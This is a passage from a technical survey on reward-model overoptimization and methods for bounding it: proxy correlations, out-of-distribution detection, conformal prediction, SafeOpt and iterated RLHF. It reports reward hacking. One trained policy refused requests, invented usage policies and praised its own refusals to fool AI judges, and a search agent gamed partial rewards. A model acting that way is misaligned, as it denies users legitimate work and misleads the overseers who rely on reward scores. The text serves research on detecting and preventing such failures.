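The average true reward under the base distribution is 0.3085. Proxy A overrates the two rare outputs, d and e. Proxy B is nearly right on every output except a, which is the most common output and is worthless.

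Three families of distributions represent training, selection and prompting. Flexible optimization, which represents training, multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, with $\lambda$ rising to 20. Selection is best-of-$n$, with $n$ up to 4,096. The prompting family can only shift probability along one fixed direction, up to a set limit. The table shows the average true reward.

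| Method | Proxy A, peak | Proxy A, end | Proxy B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimization | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Limited prompting | 0.61 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With proxy A, flexible optimization and selection first favour c, the best output, and later d and e. Quality under selection peaks at $n=8$ and falls below the base level at $n=87$. Limited prompting reaches its limit before most of the decline. With proxy B, all three methods do worse than the base from the start because they favour an output that was already common.

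The end points reflect arbitrary limits, so the table does not rank the methods. Flexible optimization also does not imitate real training, which might never find the best distribution. If one method can produce every distribution that another can, its worst possible error is at least as large, but a search through more distributions may be less likely to find that error.

### How far distance predicts failure

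For a fixed method and proxy, distance from the base predicts failure fairly well, as the 2022 curves showed. Flexible optimization and selection even peak at nearly the same KL divergence with proxy A (about 1.15 and 1.11 nats), but no distance is safe with proxy B.

A larger move can also be less harmful than a smaller one. For example, three outputs might be equally likely and all worthless, with a proxy that gives 1 to the second and 0 to the others. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% is a move of 0.28 nats and lowers the overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% is a move of only 0.013 nats but raises the overestimate to 0.40.

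In a legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the model's score fell from 42 of 84 test questions correct at step 15 of training to 28 at step 45, although the logged KL divergence never exceeded 0.01. Raw KL figures are easy to misread because training software often logs an average per token. If that is the case here, a 300-token answer had moved by about 2 nats, which makes the decline less surprising.

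The correlation between the proxy and the true reward distinguishes the two five-output cases before any optimization. Under the base distribution, it is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B. In flexible optimization, the average true reward changes with $\lambda$ at a rate exactly equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current distribution. The first step therefore helps only if the rewards are positively correlated under the base distribution, and the average true reward changes direction when their covariance reaches zero.

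A high correlation at the base does not show where that turn occurs. With a correlation of 0.93, Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality guarantees that selection by proxy A beats the base for every $n$ up to 67. This is correct and close to the real limit of 86, but quality peaked at $n=8$. Within its range, the guarantee rules out results worse than the base, but it does not rule out overoptimization.

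### When the stand-in is fooled too

Measuring either the covariance or the peak requires true scores, and a gold model's scores are true only by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold score and what people want. They also note that reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so results from using one model to judge another may not hold when people do the judging. Their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

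Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the gold score did not reveal the failure. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Some of these scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. After this training, the two kinds agreed about equally well with the gold judge on ordinary answers.

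Training language models against them gave very different results. With the judges that did not reason, the gold score eventually fell, as in 2022. With the reasoning judges, it became very high, but the answers were worthless. The language model refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment praising the refusal. This fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

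Liu and colleagues found overoptimization by reading the answers; a plot of the gold score would not have shown it. A second judge helps only if it has different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues checked their gold score against judges from an unrelated family of models, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. However, agreement on ordinary pairs failed to distinguish Liu and colleagues' two kinds of judge.

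When a task has verifiable answers, researchers can check them directly instead of relying on a stand-in for quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. But as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, a check on the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

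## Learning the boundary and widening it safely

A gold-score curve can't show where a proxy fails until a policy has passed that point. To act sooner, designers have to detect that an input is unfamiliar, estimate how wrong the proxy could be on it, and decide whether to let the policy go further. These tasks require different information, and a method that does one well may be useless for the others.

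### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector trains on examples from a base distribution and must later judge whether new inputs come from that distribution. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the training sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of base and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

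Detection is not learnable in general if the two distributions can overlap. Suppose human drivers block the highway ramp 1% of the time and an optimized policy always blocks it. If the policy makes fewer than about one in a hundred future trips, a human probably caused any given blockage. If it makes half of them, the policy probably did. The training data contain only human trips, so a detector cannot learn from them which label is better. A quantilizer always creates this kind of overlap, because it takes only actions that the base distribution can produce.

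In the longer paper *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that even when the distributions are separated, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected neural networks only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Text of limited length meets this condition, but no training sample could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts. They also consider the case where designers can narrow the familiar distribution down to a finite list of candidates. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single classifier can be nearly optimal on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

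Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs are always at least a known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, or if the two groups do not overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density. With a known distance, the detector can accept any input closer than $\tau$ to a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows.

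The sample may have to be enormous. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over ten features, each between 0 and 1, and the detector accepts an input only if some training example is within $\tau = 0.1$ of it in every feature. Each example then covers at most $0.2^{10}$ of the space, about one part in ten million. With a million examples, the detector would accept at most about a tenth of familiar inputs.

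### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not mark the edge of the reliable region. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Rejecting the unfamiliar input then makes the system less useful, and accepting the familiar one can be dangerous. In the earlier five-output example, proxy B overrated the most common output, which no such detector would flag.

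Many practical detectors measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that they look for unusual internal features or unconfident predictions in a model trained only on familiar data. Those features may be the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, just as answer length was the same for useful answers and padding. The best way to measure distance between features also depends on the unfamiliar data, which designers do not have.

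### Estimating error after optimization

Conformal prediction estimates a model's error directly from a sample of true measurements. Suppose a model predicts the quality of answers, and people have judged 99 answers that it was not trained on. If a new answer comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors. An interval that extends this far on each side of the prediction contains the true quality at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

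The argument fails if an optimizer chose the new answer because the model rated it highly. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. The training data determine which inputs the optimizer proposes, but the true value of each input stays the same. The paper's motivating case is protein design, where engineers train a model on laboratory measurements, use it to propose new proteins, and want to know whether to believe its predictions for them.

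Their solution weights each known error by a density ratio, so errors on inputs the optimizer favours count for more. When the same data both train the model and calibrate the interval, the weights must also account for how the optimizer's choices would have changed if one data point had been different. Setting aside separate calibration data avoids this complication.

In the simpler version, suppose the weights on the 99 known errors average one and the new input has a density ratio of $v$. Its share of the total weight is $v/(99+v)$, which exceeds 10% when $v$ is above 11. The known errors then can't support a finite 90% interval, so the interval becomes infinite. With 10,000 calibration points, the limit on $v$ rises to about 1,100. More data therefore allow more optimization pressure, and an infinite interval shows when there are too few data.

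Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on a dataset that measures brightness for all 8,192 combinations of 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins. They trained a model on 96 to 384 of these combinations, then sampled proteins with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted brightness. This distribution is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $1/\lambda$ with a uniform base distribution. For blue fluorescence, the intervals' coverage was close to the 90% target and was at most 92.4%. The intervals widened as $\lambda$ increased, and with little data and strong optimization, many spanned the whole range of possible brightness.

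For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising as $\lambda$ increased past 2, so the prediction alone gave no reason to stop there. But beyond $\lambda=2$, a designed protein's entire interval became less likely to lie above the brightness of one of the original proteins.

A larger test used virus shells for gene therapy, with a neural network as the model. Average interval size hardly changed between $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=4$, but at $\lambda=7$ more than 17% of designs had infinite intervals. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda$ to 4 or 5 for that problem.

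### Choosing a policy from its estimated risk

These intervals describe the designs of a policy that the engineers have already chosen. Using them to choose the policy introduces a new bias. Suppose ten candidate policies each cause harm 6% of the time, the limit is 5%, and each risk estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. There is about a 97% chance that at least one candidate appears to meet the limit, even though none does.

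*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this selection. The method starts with a safe policy and an optimized one, and caps the density ratio between them. Raising the cap moves the resulting policy from nearly the safe one to nearly the optimized one. The method estimates the risk at each cap from harms recorded under the safe policy. It works upwards from the safest cap and stops before the first one whose estimate, with an added margin, exceeds the designers' limit, even if a higher cap looks safe.

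Using calibration data to set the cap can allow more optimization than the density-ratio bound alone. If the safe policy causes harm 1% of the time and the limit is 5%, that bound allows a cap of only 5, because it has to hold even if every harmful action becomes five times as likely. Calibration data may show that the optimized policy mostly avoids harmful actions, in which case a higher cap is safe.

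Prinster and colleagues guarantee that average harm stays within the limit for a finite sample. They assume that harm is bounded, that the environment does not change, and that no single data point affects the calibration too much. In their biomolecular experiments, moderate risk limits sometimes improved the final designs because the optimizer wasted fewer tests on infeasible molecules.

### Expanding a safe set

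Conformal methods reweight data that the designers already have. To go beyond what those data support, the designers have to collect more, and collecting it may do harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best option while testing only options it can show to be safe.

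SafeOpt needs a safety threshold $h$, at least one option known to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how quickly the true objective can change from one option to the next. It models the objective with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every option. If $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for a safe option $x$, SafeOpt certifies every option $x'$ for which

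$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ \ge\ h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two options.

Suppose the city can set how assertively its cars merge on a scale from 0 to 10. The true objective is the number of minutes saved per commute, which must not fall below zero. Each step on the scale changes the saving by at most 2 minutes. The city knows that a setting of 3 is safe, and trials there put the saving between 2 and 3 minutes. At a setting of 4, the saving must be at least $2-2\times1=0$, so the city can safely test 4. The table continues this process for higher settings.

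| Setting tested | Minutes saved, confidence interval | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 5.5 |
| 5.5 | 1 to 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.2 to 1 | 6.1 |

Each test enlarges the safe set, but the steps shrink as the saving approaches zero. If settings between 6.5 and 7.5 make commutes longer, the city will never certify anything beyond them, even if a setting of 10 would save more time than any other. Sui and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any algorithm that relies on SafeOpt's assumptions and measures the objective with the same precision.

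The rule can get stuck even without a real gap. Suppose the city can change the setting only in steps of 0.2, and the saving stays at 0.3 minutes over a long stretch. Every setting there is safe, but $0.3-2\times0.2$ is negative, so the rule cannot certify the next setting.

SafeOpt must balance enlarging the safe set against finding the best option inside it. It chooses among safe options that might be the best and those whose measurement might show that more options are safe, then tests whichever is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every test is safe and the algorithm eventually finds an option close to the best it can reach. A simpler variant that always tested the most promising safe option sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre options at the edge of the set.

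In experiments with film ratings and with data on spinal stimulation in injured rats, SafeOpt rarely tested anything below the threshold, while an ordinary optimizer soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune flight controllers, starting from a controller known to be safe.

Two of SafeOpt's requirements are hard to meet with language models. First, it must measure the true objective at every step, though the measurements can be noisy. If it measured only the proxy, it would expand into any region where the proxy is high, as the classical radius rule does when the model and the check both use the proxy. Second, the limit $L$ must be correct. In the example, if the saving could fall by 4 minutes per step, the test at 5.5 might make commutes 3 minutes longer. With language models, changing one word can make a good answer useless,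 so any valid $L$ might be too large to certify much.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers who train from human feedback can widen the region by repeatedly retraining the reward model on judgements of the policy's new outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds.

They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a new proxy learned from the gold model's choices between them. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most results come from eight runs.

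In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at that distance. Gains slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained with every method.

Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the last round, this proxy also had four times as much data, which would help anyway. But proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 labels also prevented the collapse, so it mattered that the labels came from the current policy. That comparison rests on only four runs. Averaging the scores or parameters of proxies from different rounds did no better than using the latest proxy. With the larger proxies, averaging scores or taking the lowest score came close to training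 on all the labels.

Wolf and colleagues also ask whether the process converges. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then retraining the reward model on that policy's outputs gives the same reward model again. A theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. They note that this condition generally fails here, because a slight change in rewards can lead to a very different optimal policy.

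Retraining a reward model that is too simple can replace one error with the opposite one. Suppose the best answers have about 200 words, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. After training on answers of 50 to 150 words, it scores longer answers higher, and the policy starts writing 500 words. If it is then retrained on those 500-word answers alone, it learns that shorter is better, and the policy writes almost nothing. Keeping the old labels would help only if the reward model could give its highest score to a middle length.

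Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a worse outcome, in which retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. They found it particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's outputs will shape the next one. If the reward model $r$ learns from true quality $V$ by squared error, a policy that took this influence into account would maximize

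$$r-(r-V)\,\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla r$$

apart from the usual KL penalty. Here $\nabla r$ shows how an answer's reward depends on the reward model's parameters, $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla r$ over the policy's answers, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss.

The factor after $(r-V)$ is never negative on average over the policy's answers, so the correction tends to penalize overrated answers, because retraining on them would lower the rewards of the policy's other answers. The factor can still be negative for an individual answer, and the policy then gains if that answer is overrated. Gauthier and colleagues add an approximate version of the correction to training and report that it prevented collapse in small simulations and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

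Updating more often does not solve the problem by itself. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and the policy in alternation as new preferences arrive. It reports that earlier algorithms of this type collapsed after some number of batches, and that a small change to the policy's update rule avoided this without slowing training.

### The boundary is also a proxy

The main objection to all of these methods is that a learned boundary is itself a proxy for the reliable region, which nobody can observe directly. An optimizer that has to stay inside the learned boundary will benefit from errors in the boundary.

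A detector that catches 99% of exploits allows best-of-n sampling to draw a hundred times as many samples, or about 4.6 more nats of KL divergence, at the same risk of selecting an exploit. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's answers exploits the proxy and scores above every honest answer. Without the detector, best-of-1,000 sampling selects an exploit 63% of the time. The detector lowers this to 1%, but the risk is back to 63% at 100,000 samples. The detector helps less when a policy is trained on the proxy, because a policy that finds one undetected exploit can repeat it in every answer.

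One reply is to limit optimization pressure on the detector as well. In this example, undetected exploits make up one in 100,000 base answers. With a density-ratio cap of 100, they can make up at most one in 1,000 of the policy's answers. Without the detector, the same cap would allow one in ten. This reply assumes the designers know the rate of undetected exploits in the base distribution. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, they would need to judge about 300,000 answers carefully and find no undetected exploits.

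Another reply is to keep collecting true labels from the current policy, so that people can find new exploits and correct the boundary. This works only if the judges can recognize an exploit, and the invented usage policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled two strong AI judges. The exploit must also be common enough to appear in the sample, which the overrated string of text was not. Early mistakes must be tolerable too, because the labels arrive after the policy has acted.

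Designers could also move in small steps, as SafeOpt does, so that each new policy stays close to one they have checked. This assumes that the true objective changes gradually as the policy changes, and that distance between policies reflects differences in what they do. It also requires a check after every step, because small steps can add up to a large change.

### Resetting the base

Limits on separate rounds compound, as PPO's limits on separate updates do. If each round may make any output at most $B$ times as likely as in the previous round, then after $k$ rounds

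$$\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0}=\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{k-1}}\cdot\frac{\pi_{k-1}}{\pi_{k-2}}\cdots\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\ \le\ B^k.$$

If the designers measured hidden cost only at the start, the guarantee for round $k$ allows it to grow by a factor of up to $B^k$, even if they call the latest policy the new base. If they measure it again under $\pi_{k-1}$, hidden cost after round $k$ can be at most $B$ times the new measurement.

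In the table, an exploit occurs in 0.1% of answers at the start, and each round may at most double its probability. The designers tolerate a rate of 1%. The proxy begins to favour the exploit in the fourth round. Measurements are exact.

| Round | Actual rate | Limit from the first measurement | Limit from the latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
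| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 12.8% | 1.6% |

The designers have to stop after round 3 if they use only the first measurement. If they take a new one each time, they can continue through round 6 and still stop before the rate passes 1%.

The designers have to estimate the exploit rate from samples, and before each round they must show that it is at most 0.5%. About 600 judged answers with no exploits are enough for 95% confidence in one round, but the chances of error add up over ten rounds. Keeping the total risk of a mistake below 5% takes about 1,060 exploit-free answers per round. The designers would probably stop before round 6, because a sample that large would usually contain some exploits once the rate reached 0.4%.

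These figures assume a fresh sample from each policy after its training has finished. Reusing older labels would reduce the number of new ones needed, but the older labels influenced the policy they would be used to test. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that reweighting each sample by its density ratio does not explicitly account for this dependence. The paper builds on Prinster and colleagues' method and aims for limits that hold with high probability, not only on average.

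New labels must also inform the decision to continue training. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest policy, the policy moved further and further from the original model, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The gold model supplied new labels every round, but they were used only to retrain the proxy, not to reject rounds that had made the policy worse. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but did not recover the runs that had gone furthest wrong. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, although it discarded the policy's progress each round and kept only the improved reward model.
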